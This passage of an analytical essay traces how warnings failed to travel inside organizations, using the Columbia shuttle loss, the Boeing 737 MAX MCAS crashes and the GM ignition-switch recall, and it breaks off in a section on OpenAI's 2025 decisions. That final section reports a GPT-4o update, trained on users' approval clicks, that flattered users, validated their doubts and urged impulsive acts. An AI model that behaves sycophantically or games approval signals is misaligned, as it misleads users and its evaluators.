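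Like McCormack, the engineers had decided that their analysis showed no threat to the flight, and when a manager at Johnson asked several of them about it the following Monday, they all agreed. But they still wanted the pictures, and the managers didn't share their sense of how little evidence supported the conclusion.

### Would the pictures have helped?

Ham and Schomburg both said during the flight that nothing could be done about serious damage, but nobody had studied the question. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to study it. NASA found that the crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February by saving supplies. Technicians working around the clock could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew would then have crossed to it by spacewalk. An improvised repair was also possible, but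 NASA rated it high risk.

The rescue would have required a flawless countdown and a willingness to expose Atlantis to the same foam. Managers also had to be certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, the day Ham stopped the military's preparations. By then even a perfect photograph might have come too late. Page had asked for pictures on the second day, and NASA's rescue timeline assumed that managers would request them on the third.

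### The same causes twice

The Board blamed NASA's management practices as much as the foam, in a passage quoted by Spaceflight Now. It found that safety staff attended the main meetings but hardly spoke. As before the Challenger accident, they lacked the independence to challenge the program. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, heard about a possible request for images but deferred to the shuttle's managers.

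Vaughan joined the Board's staff and wrote most of "History as Cause", chapter 8 of its report. The chapter traces the Challenger and Columbia accidents to the same organizational system. Decisions in the White House and Congress left NASA short of money. The agency responded with tight schedules and a preference for efficiency, which influenced how engineers and managers judged risk. Vaughan concludes in *NASA Cultures* that NASA hadn't fixed these causes after Challenger.

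The history of NASA's safety offices supports Vaughan's argument. In 1986 the Rogers Commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office that July but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at the field centers still got most of their funding from the programs they were checking. Government auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, and a review team found in 1999 that the safety organization still wasn't independent enough. According to Columbia Magazine, a woman in tears told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again," at a lunch after the Columbia report came out.

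Despite this broad explanation, the Board did not excuse individuals. Spaceflight Now quotes the Board's statement that they must always take responsibility for their actions, although replacing them wouldn't solve NASA's problems.

### What NASA changed

The Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to meet before the shuttle could fly again, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. It wanted NASA to photograph every shuttle in orbit routinely, so that nobody would have to prove the photographs were needed. It also asked for ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in space, and for the Mission Management Team to train for emergencies with many unknowns.

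The main organizational remedy was an independent technical authority, modeled partly on the US Navy's reactor and submarine safety programs. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. If it had existed in October 2002, Dittemore's meeting could not have turned down the analysts' recommendation.

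NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, at its Langley center in Virginia, to run tests and analyses independently of the programs. Engineers can take a concern there without going through their program's managers. During Columbia's flight, Bob Daugherty, a Langley engineer, wanted to simulate a landing with two flat tires. He and a colleague at Johnson first ruled it out because managers hadn't formally requested it, then planned to do it after hours because astronauts were training in the simulator. He sent his favorable results widely but showed the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson.

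After the technical repairs, the next shuttle to fly, in 2005, still shed a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank, which forced another pause and redesign, according to BTW Media.

The clearest test of the new arrangements came before the flight after that, in 2006. O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, declined to approve the launch because foam might still come off the tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the astronauts could shelter on the space station if their shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely. This time the objection and the reasons for it had reached the person deciding, and O'Connor no longer deferred to the program, but the independent experts still could not stop the launch.

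After Columbia, the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. That record is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the shuttle program's first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely.

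## Boeing 737 MAX: what Boeing's units knew about its flight-control software

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both cases a faulty sensor set off flight-control software that pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing's engineers had discussed this kind of failure years earlier. Unlike NASA, which both flew the shuttle and judged whether it was safe, Boeing needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and sold its aircraft to airlines, so a warning could also fail to reach the FAA or the airlines. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020),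 which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle less smoothly near a stall than FAA rules require. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that didn't work well enough, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down.

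Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. Boeing had put more safeguards into an earlier MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the stick.

At first, MCAS on the MAX could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airliners rarely meet. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed. Investigators of the crash found in a simulator that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy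 to move.

Boeing assumed that a false activation would look like a runaway stabilizer, a fault pilots already trained for, and that they would respond within four seconds. It therefore judged that the failure wasn't dangerous enough to require a second sensor, so it accepted a single one. FAA guidance says that the failure of one part should never cause a catastrophe, so a single sensor would have been hard to justify if Boeing had expected some pilots to be too slow. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would react when a bad sensor also set off several other alarms. Indonesia's investigators called the assumptions about pilots "incorrect", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

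### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees approve some designs and documents on its behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing paid these authorized representatives, but in this role they were supposed to protect the interests of the FAA and the flying public. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

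The FAA at first kept approval of the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. The analyses belonged to separate certification plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the flight computer. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments, which made the system's implications hard to recognize. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the representatives.

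In December 2015 one of the representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft against MCAS, another asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. A different engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was no, except that a pilot who kept countering MCAS might gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

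Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided that faulty sensor data didn't call for a redesign. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques. At least within the engineering group, the warnings reached the people who could have changed the design, who considered them and made the wrong decision.

### The enlarged authority

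Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS on 30 March 2016. Teal later told the committee that he hadn't known then that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said of the engineers that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me"; they reported to the heads of their specialties rather than to him.

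A few hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an official in the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. He asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about it that day. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought someone should have told him.

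Boeing's engineers revised their internal requirements sheet for MCAS that same day. They didn't revise several of the documents that supported certification:

| Document | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Internal requirements sheet | Boeing revised it in March 2016 and three more times by June 2018 |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing didn't add the low-speed function |
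| Table of hazards | It still gave the old limits when the FAA certified the aircraft |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Boeing had finished it before the change and decided not to repeat it |

When the committee's staff asked Teal whose job it was to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS, he answered that "the certification plans would have to be updated."

Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff saw this during certification flights. If so, some FAA staff knew by the time the agency certified the aircraft, but they weren't the ones deciding what to teach pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that pilots who certify an aircraft and pilots who evaluate how airlines will operate it may each lack information the other group has.

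In July 2014, two years before the redesign, Forkner and a colleague described MCAS to Southwest Airlines on two slides of a 75-page presentation. The information didn't reach Southwest's pilots. Most MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the Lion Air crash.

### The pilot who took ten seconds

In November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about a simulator session in which the stabilizer ran away during a tight turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", which in FAA terms means the likely loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough."

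Boeing recorded the slow response in six versions of its requirements sheet between 2015 and 2018, in almost the same words each time. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received the sheets. Boeing has found no record that anyone gave them to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it. Leverkuhn told the committee he hadn't known about the slow response, and Teal said he had learned of it only while preparing for his 2020 interview. The committee found no sign that airlines or pilots knew either. The slow response became public in the records of a House hearing in October 2019, after both crashes.

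Teal told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots didn't intervene, and the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, gave a similar answer. But the rating depended on how likely pilots were to respond in time, and one of two professional test pilots had failed to do so. Two pilots are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result was a good reason to test more, especially after Boeing made MCAS stronger.

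Delegation also makes it harder to say what the FAA knew. If a representative's knowledge counts as the agency's, the FAA knew about the slow pilot from 2015 on, even though apparently none of its own staff did.

### The alert that didn't work

The MAX was supposed to show pilots an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In January 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the alert should work only on aircraft with an optional dial that displayed the angle of attack. In November Boeing said the alert shouldn't depend on the dial, and Collins wrote the software that way. In July 2015, while fixing a different fault, Collins made the alert depend on the dial again. Boeing tested the fix and accepted it without noticing the change. Fewer than a fifth of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first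 crash had the dial.

Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. Its engineers, its pilots and an authorized representative decided that the missing alert didn't make the aircraft unsafe and that a repair could wait until 2020. In October an employee who wanted to tell pilots what they might be missing wrote, "I still think we need a bulletin." Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Two months before the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave the airline a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

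Boeing says its senior leaders learned of the problem only after the crash. The company mentioned the problem indirectly in a bulletin on 6 November 2018, which listed the alert among the signs of a bad sensor "if the AOA indicator option is installed." Boeing explained it publicly in May 2019, after news reports. The FAA agreed that the alert wasn't necessary for safety, but said it had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design.

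The three pieces of information stopped at different places:

| Information | Who knew at Boeing | When the FAA learned | When airlines learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS's greater authority | Engineers, Leverkuhn and Teal, from March 2016 | Some staff before certification, by Boeing's account; the official who approved the manual change didn't know | After the first crash |
| The ten-second response | An engineer and test pilots from 2012; at least four representatives from 2015 | No record that it learned before either crash | No sign that they learned before either crash |
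| The missing alert | Engineers, pilots and a representative, from August 2017 | After the first crash | A hint in November 2018; a public explanation in May 2019 |

### Between the crashes

Lion Air also had a warning that was not fully passed on. The day before the crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several of the cockpit warnings, but not the stabilizer's movements or how the crew had stopped them. Indonesia's final report listed the incomplete log among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. A working alert might also have pointed that crew, and then the mechanics, to the bad sensor.

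After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to unwanted stabilizer movement but at first did not mention MCAS. Boeing's bulletin of 6 November described repeated nose-down movements and referred pilots to the checklist for a runaway stabilizer. The FAA issued an emergency order the next day. It had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Dickson later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. On 10 November, after requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS.

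Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the order had not been enough to prevent a second accident. It required no training on MCAS, and the signs of a bad sensor looked very different from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the second crew did cut the power to the stabilizer but couldn't move it back by hand. Shortly before the crash, with the power apparently back on, the stabilizer moved nose-down again.

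On 27 November 2018 Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines pilots and predicted new software in "maybe six weeks-ish". The MAX was still flying with the old version when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed fifteen weeks later. The FAA had already estimated, in an analysis dated 3 December, that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 17 December Boeing told the agency that it hadn't updated the hazard table or repeated the failure analysis after the redesign, but maintained that it had broken no rules. An FAA review early in 2019 also concluded that Boeing had broken no rules.

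The committee later asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, whether what the agency learned after the first crash had raised serious concerns for him. He said it hadn't, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. The FAA knew about the single sensor and the redesign before the second crash, so structural secrecy explains much less of that crash than of the first. The FAA decided that instructions to pilots would keep the MAX safe enough until Boeing finished the software. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and was the last aviation authority to do so.

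### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group. The department agreed to defer prosecution, and Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The agreement attributed the deceit to two technical pilots and said that senior management hadn't facilitated it. In November 2016, after MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator, one of those pilots, Forkner, messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from a table of differences between the MAX and older 737s.

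Prosecutors tried Forkner for fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022, but the verdict doesn't show that the FAA's training group had the facts about the redesign.

The case against Boeing reopened after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In 2025 the department offered to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the government's request, though he disagreed with the decision to drop it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente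 para siempre, del juicio*). The dismissal left Boeing without a conviction over the crashes. Civil cases have continued, and in August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Shareholders had also sued Boeing's directors.

### Structure or concealment?

Two pilots' actions might explain why the FAA's training group didn't hear about the redesign, but not the outdated safety documents, the unshared simulator result or the missing alert.

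There is also evidence of intent beyond those two pilots. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees planned to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, stressing how new MCAS was could lead to "greater certification and training impact." An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing had committed internally to letting pilots of older 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training, and MCAS put that at risk.

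Boeing responds that it repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA and airlines, by name and as a new system. The committee accepts that Boeing didn't hide it from regulators, and says it is hard to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deceptive or just poor judgment. But the people who wrote the plan wanted less scrutiny, and the way the FAA divided its work helped them get it. Officials who thought MCAS was a small addition to Speed Trim had little reason to ask for details, and no single group at the agency had all the information about MCAS.

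Structural secrecy explains the ten-second result better than concealment does. Boeing's engineers recorded the result repeatedly, and the evidence doesn't show that anyone decided to keep it from the FAA. The missing alert comes closest to concealment. Several people knew that most aircraft lacked it, and Boeing drafted a notice, withheld it and kept delivering aircraft. The committee's conclusion that Boeing had in essence chosen to conceal the defect is reasonable, but the committee found no explanation for why Boeing never sent the notice, and the people who reviewed the defect had judged it harmless.

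### Reporting within Boeing in 2024

Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020 and ordered an independent review of how companies such as Boeing use the powers the FAA delegates to them. The FAA's expert panel for the review interviewed more than 250 Boeing employees and published its findings in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Boeing offered several ways to report a safety concern, but employees were confused about which to use and unsure what happened to their reports.

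Boeing had also changed who managed the authorized representatives, to protect them from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs. Representatives therefore still had a reason to withhold unwelcome information from the FAA.

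## The General Motors ignition switch: a defect nobody put together

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars, chiefly the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The GM engineers who studied the stalls considered them a nuisance because they didn't realize that the airbags were disabled too, whereas the Boeing engineer who reported the ten-second simulator result could see at once that it might be catastrophic.

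### Two facts

A spring and plunger inside the switch held the key in place. GM's specification called for a twisting force of at least 15 newton-centimeters to turn the key from "run" to "accessory", roughly the pull of a five-ounce weight on a four-inch lever. Early versions fell below that minimum in tests in 2001 and 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM later admitted this in an agreement with prosecutors, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The agreement doesn't name the engineer, but Fortune (2014) identified him as Ray DeGiorgio. The switch turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move it.

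The airbags depended on a control module that lost power when the key left "run". According to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, GM originally wanted this so that airbags wouldn't injure people in parked cars. Some employees understood by 2001 that switching off the ignition would disable the airbags, but the engineers who investigated the Cobalt's stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not. Their failure to understand this amazed Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to find out what had gone wrong (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

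| Group at GM | The stalls | The airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers considering changes to new cars | Studied them from November 2004 | Didn't realize that a stall disabled them |
| Product Investigations, responsible for cars already on the road | Reproduced them in 2005 | Took up failures in Cobalts in 2007, then did no follow-up |
| Safety lawyers | One approved a press statement about them in 2005 | Met Product Investigations about the failures in 2011 |
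| Litigation lawyers and the engineer who assisted them | Found the 2005 bulletin about the switch in 2012 | The engineer tracked failures in Cobalts from 2007 |

Departmental boundaries explain only some of this. The same manager ran Product Investigations day to day in both 2005 and 2007. He had test-driven a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could shut off the engine, but he didn't connect this with the airbag failures that reached his group two years later.

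### Why a stall didn't count

GM graded problems from 1, the most severe, to 4. A federal appeals court recounted in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016) that GM gave the stalls a 3 and treated them as a customer satisfaction issue, although a driver whose car stalled at highway speed also lost power steering and power brakes. Under that classification, someone had to show that fixing the problem was worth the money. If GM had classified the stalls as a safety defect, it would have had to report them to its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days.

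GM closed its first engineering inquiry into the switch in March 2005 because no fix offered "an acceptable business case." It also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have reduced the key ring's leverage for less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager thought that losing power steering and brakes made this a safety problem whatever the fix cost, but he lost the argument, and nobody, including him, connected the switch to the airbags. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that GM's committee for changes to cars in production drew members from different vehicle systems so that they could recognize when a problem in one affected another. The engineers still debated the switch as a question of cost.

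In February 2005, GM warned its dealers that the key could turn too easily and cause "Engine Stalls". A fuller bulletin in December left out the word "stall", so a dealer who searched for that word wouldn't find the bulletin. The Product Investigations manager who had test-driven the Cobalt ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, though GM's staff still believed the problem was harmless. The bulletin offered a key insert to customers who complained, and only about 430 received one.

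### The new switch with the old number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger, which took much more force to turn. GM normally gave a changed part a new number, but he kept the old one, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. Cars already on the road kept the weak switch.

Keeping the same part number for the new switch hid the explanation for later investigators' best clue. The airbag failures seemed to affect Cobalts from model years 2005 to 2007 but not later ones. A change of switch in 2006 would have explained this, but the parts records suggested that all the cars had the same switch. In 2012 GM's engineers tested old switches at a salvage yard, at first with bait-shop scales meant for weighing fish, and found that the force needed to turn the key rose partway through the 2007 model year. When the lead investigator asked DeGiorgio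 about the difference, he said that nothing relevant had changed.

The explanation came from a lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash in Georgia. In April 2013 he showed DeGiorgio X-rays of two switches with plungers of different lengths. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. He later said he had told his superiors and they had advised him to leave it to the legal department. GM received the supplier's paperwork that October.

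DeGiorgio's denials misled the investigators, but other engineers knew about the new switch. GM's files also included a March 2007 note, from an inquiry into a different problem with the Ion, that he had increased the force. The people investigating the airbags in 2012 still didn't know about the change.

### The trooper's report

In October 2006 a Cobalt ran off a road in Wisconsin, its airbags failed to deploy, and two teenagers died. Keith Young, a state trooper, found the ignition switch in the "accessory" position. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), he then found GM's bulletin to dealers and five complaints to federal regulators about Cobalts stalling, three of them from drivers whose legs had touched the ignition or key chain. He concluded that the key had slipped before the crash and disabled the airbags.

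Young had solved the problem without access to GM's engineers. He had a wrecked car in which he could see both the key's position and the undeployed airbags, and he was trying to explain a crash, whereas GM's committees had been deciding whether a nuisance was worth fixing.

His February 2007 report went into the files of GM's legal department. That April, an Indiana University team investigating the crash for NHTSA reached the same conclusion. In July 2012, after an expert for another crash victim cited the university's study, GM's airbag lawyer forwarded it to Product Investigations. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes Valukas as writing that GM's engineers didn't accept this "correct answer" until January 2014.

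NHTSA also failed to use the answer. Young told Lincoln Daily News that he had shared his findings with the agency's contractor, yet prosecutors later said the agency did not know about the defective switch until 2014.

### Twenty months to a recall

By July 2011 GM's lawyers were worried enough to call a meeting with Product Investigations. An engineer showed photographs of three serious crashes and pointed out that the key had often been recorded in the "off" or "accessory" position. The investigator assigned to the problem made little progress in the next six months. In May 2012, an electrical engineer told a group chaired by a vice president that the switch was the cause. Tests a week later confirmed that it was too weak.

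From then on, people who could have started a recall had both facts. Instead of starting one, they met outside the formal recall process to settle on a remedy, secure enough parts and work out why later cars seemed unaffected. That July a newly hired lawyer asked why GM hadn't recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues said the engineers were looking into it, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. In October GM's safety director and others assured NHTSA that the company handled safety problems promptly. GM hadn't told dealers about the weak switch, and they sold about 800 used cars that had it after GM had certified the cars as safe.

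A committee of three vice presidents finally approved the recall on 31 January 2014. It covered about 700,000 cars at first and eventually 2.59 million. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch might have stopped a front airbag from deploying. The fund GM created to compensate victims accepted claims for 124 deaths, and Bloomberg (2015) also linked 124 deaths to the switch.

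In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, and they deferred the case for three years. They had to rely on general criminal laws because Congress had set no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late.

### The Valukas investigation

Valukas and his law firm, Jenner & Block, interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents, including the contents of top executives' hard drives. They checked witnesses' accounts against these records. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he couldn't identify who had made the decisions.

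He described two habits that help explain why. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show who was responsible. The nod in particular makes a warning hard to trace, because the next group sees an agreed plan and assumes someone is working on it. Employees also spent years searching for the "root cause", which became a reason not to act.

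Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and cleared Mary Barra, the chief executive, and Michael Millikin, the general counsel. Insurance Journal reported that top officials had known few details about the switches. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer.

Critics thought Valukas had protected GM's top leadership. He chaired a firm that was already GM's outside counsel, and in 2015 prosecutors addressed their settlement letter to him and two colleagues as GM's lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report in effect "a corporate defense against criminal charges." The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* criticized him for not considering 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA. The group also argued that he had wrongly accepted GM's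 account of the problem as an airbag defect, since stalling alone had led to more than 300 safety recalls.

If a stall was dangerous in itself, the people who reproduced the stalls in 2005 had enough to justify a recall without connecting two facts, and they rejected the warning. GM's own conduct supports this argument. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts over an unrelated power-steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. The weak switch could also cut power steering. In GM's favor, NHTSA had agreed in 2005 that stalls weren't necessarily safety defects.

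Valukas's account has some outside support. Upton (2014), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Fred Upton*, said a House committee's own investigation matched the findings. Prosecutors traced knowledge of the airbag problem to GM's safety director and a safety lawyer, and their account doesn't implicate Barra. But the vice president who chaired the May 2012 meeting had heard the explanation 20 months before the recall. Two senators thought the findings justified firing Millikin, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM CEO Defends Chief Counsel in Senate Testimony* (2014). Even if he knew nothing about the defect, his department had been settling lawsuits over it, and it was his job to make sure he heard about such a pattern.

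### What the courts decided GM knew

GM's knowledge also mattered in its June 2009 bankruptcy. Within 40 days, a new company bought most of the business under a court order that protected it from most of the old company's liabilities. Most car owners were notified of the sale only through newspapers. That was enough for people whose claims GM couldn't reasonably have identified, but anyone with a "known" claim was entitled to individual notice. Owners seeking an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion for economic losses argued that GM had known about the switch.

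Judge Robert Gerber's *Decision on Motion to Enforce Sale Order* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2015) held that enough people at GM had known about the defect for their knowledge to count as the company's. Both sides accepted that at least 24 engineers, senior managers and lawyers had known about it before the bankruptcy sale. Gerber refused to attribute their knowledge to GM automatically, and he doubted that the knowledge of one or very few people in a large company would be enough. But he found that these 24 were a "critical mass", numerous and senior enough to influence who received notice. He set a stricter test for fraud on the court, requiring knowledge and intent linked to what GM had told the court.

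In 2016 the appeals court upheld Gerber's finding about what GM knew, and gave three reasons. GM's staff had essentially connected the switch, the stalls and the airbag failures by May 2009. Even if they hadn't, GM should have known, because its engineers, lawyers and safety teams had all failed to follow up leads. Even without the connection, GM knew about the stalls and the airbag failures, and owners could have brought claims over either. The court also allowed claims over the switch, most of which Gerber had blocked, to proceed against the new company.

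Prosecutors, by contrast, charged GM with concealment only from the spring of 2012 onward. They had to show that people at the new company understood the danger and hid it, while the bankruptcy courts had to decide whether the old company was required to notify owners by letter.

The facts GM admitted don't show that DeGiorgio, or anyone investigating the stalls in 2004 and 2005, connected the switch with the airbags. For those years, the claim that GM actually knew of the airbag danger therefore depends on combining what different people knew. If DeGiorgio had known about the weak switch, the disabled airbags and the deaths, the case would be a poor test of collective knowledge, because a court could have imputed his knowledge to GM without adding anyone else's. Combining the facts is also simpler here than in the earlier pooling example, because it requires no estimate of probability. If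 the key can slip out of "run" while the car is moving, and the airbags need the key in "run", the airbags can fail in a crash.

Neither court needed to combine the facts in this way. Gerber counted people who were aware of the defect, without separating those who knew about the stalls from those who knew about the airbags. The appeals court relied on the link that staff had made by 2009 and on GM's lack of care, and it treated the two facts as separate grounds for a claim. In any case, Young's report had put both facts in a single document in GM's files in February 2007, so nobody had to combine them after that. But Gerber thought that information buried somewhere in a company's records was far from enough for a court to treat the company as knowing about a claim.

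## OpenAI in 2025: a flattering model update and a flagged user

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, made two decisions in 2025 that it later regretted. In April it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although the new version had seemed wrong to some of its testers. In June it banned a user who had described gun violence to the chatbot, but it didn't tell the police. The following February that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. GM's staff took years to connect the weak switch with the airbags, whereas some of OpenAI's employees had voiced doubts before each decision.

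### The GPT-4o update

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in AI models as seeking human approval through overly flattering or agreeable answers. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for its models, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

In April 2025 ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal probably made the model more agreeable, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal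 that had kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally looked good in automated tests of its personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to it at length, a practice the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy.

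The good result in the user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges these trials partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well in the trial whether or not its answers had improved.

OpenAI then had to choose between favorable numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI uses "we" throughout, so it doesn't identify who weighed the evidence, and it doesn't say how many testers had doubts.

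The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI published on 29 April.

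### Why no release test measured sycophancy

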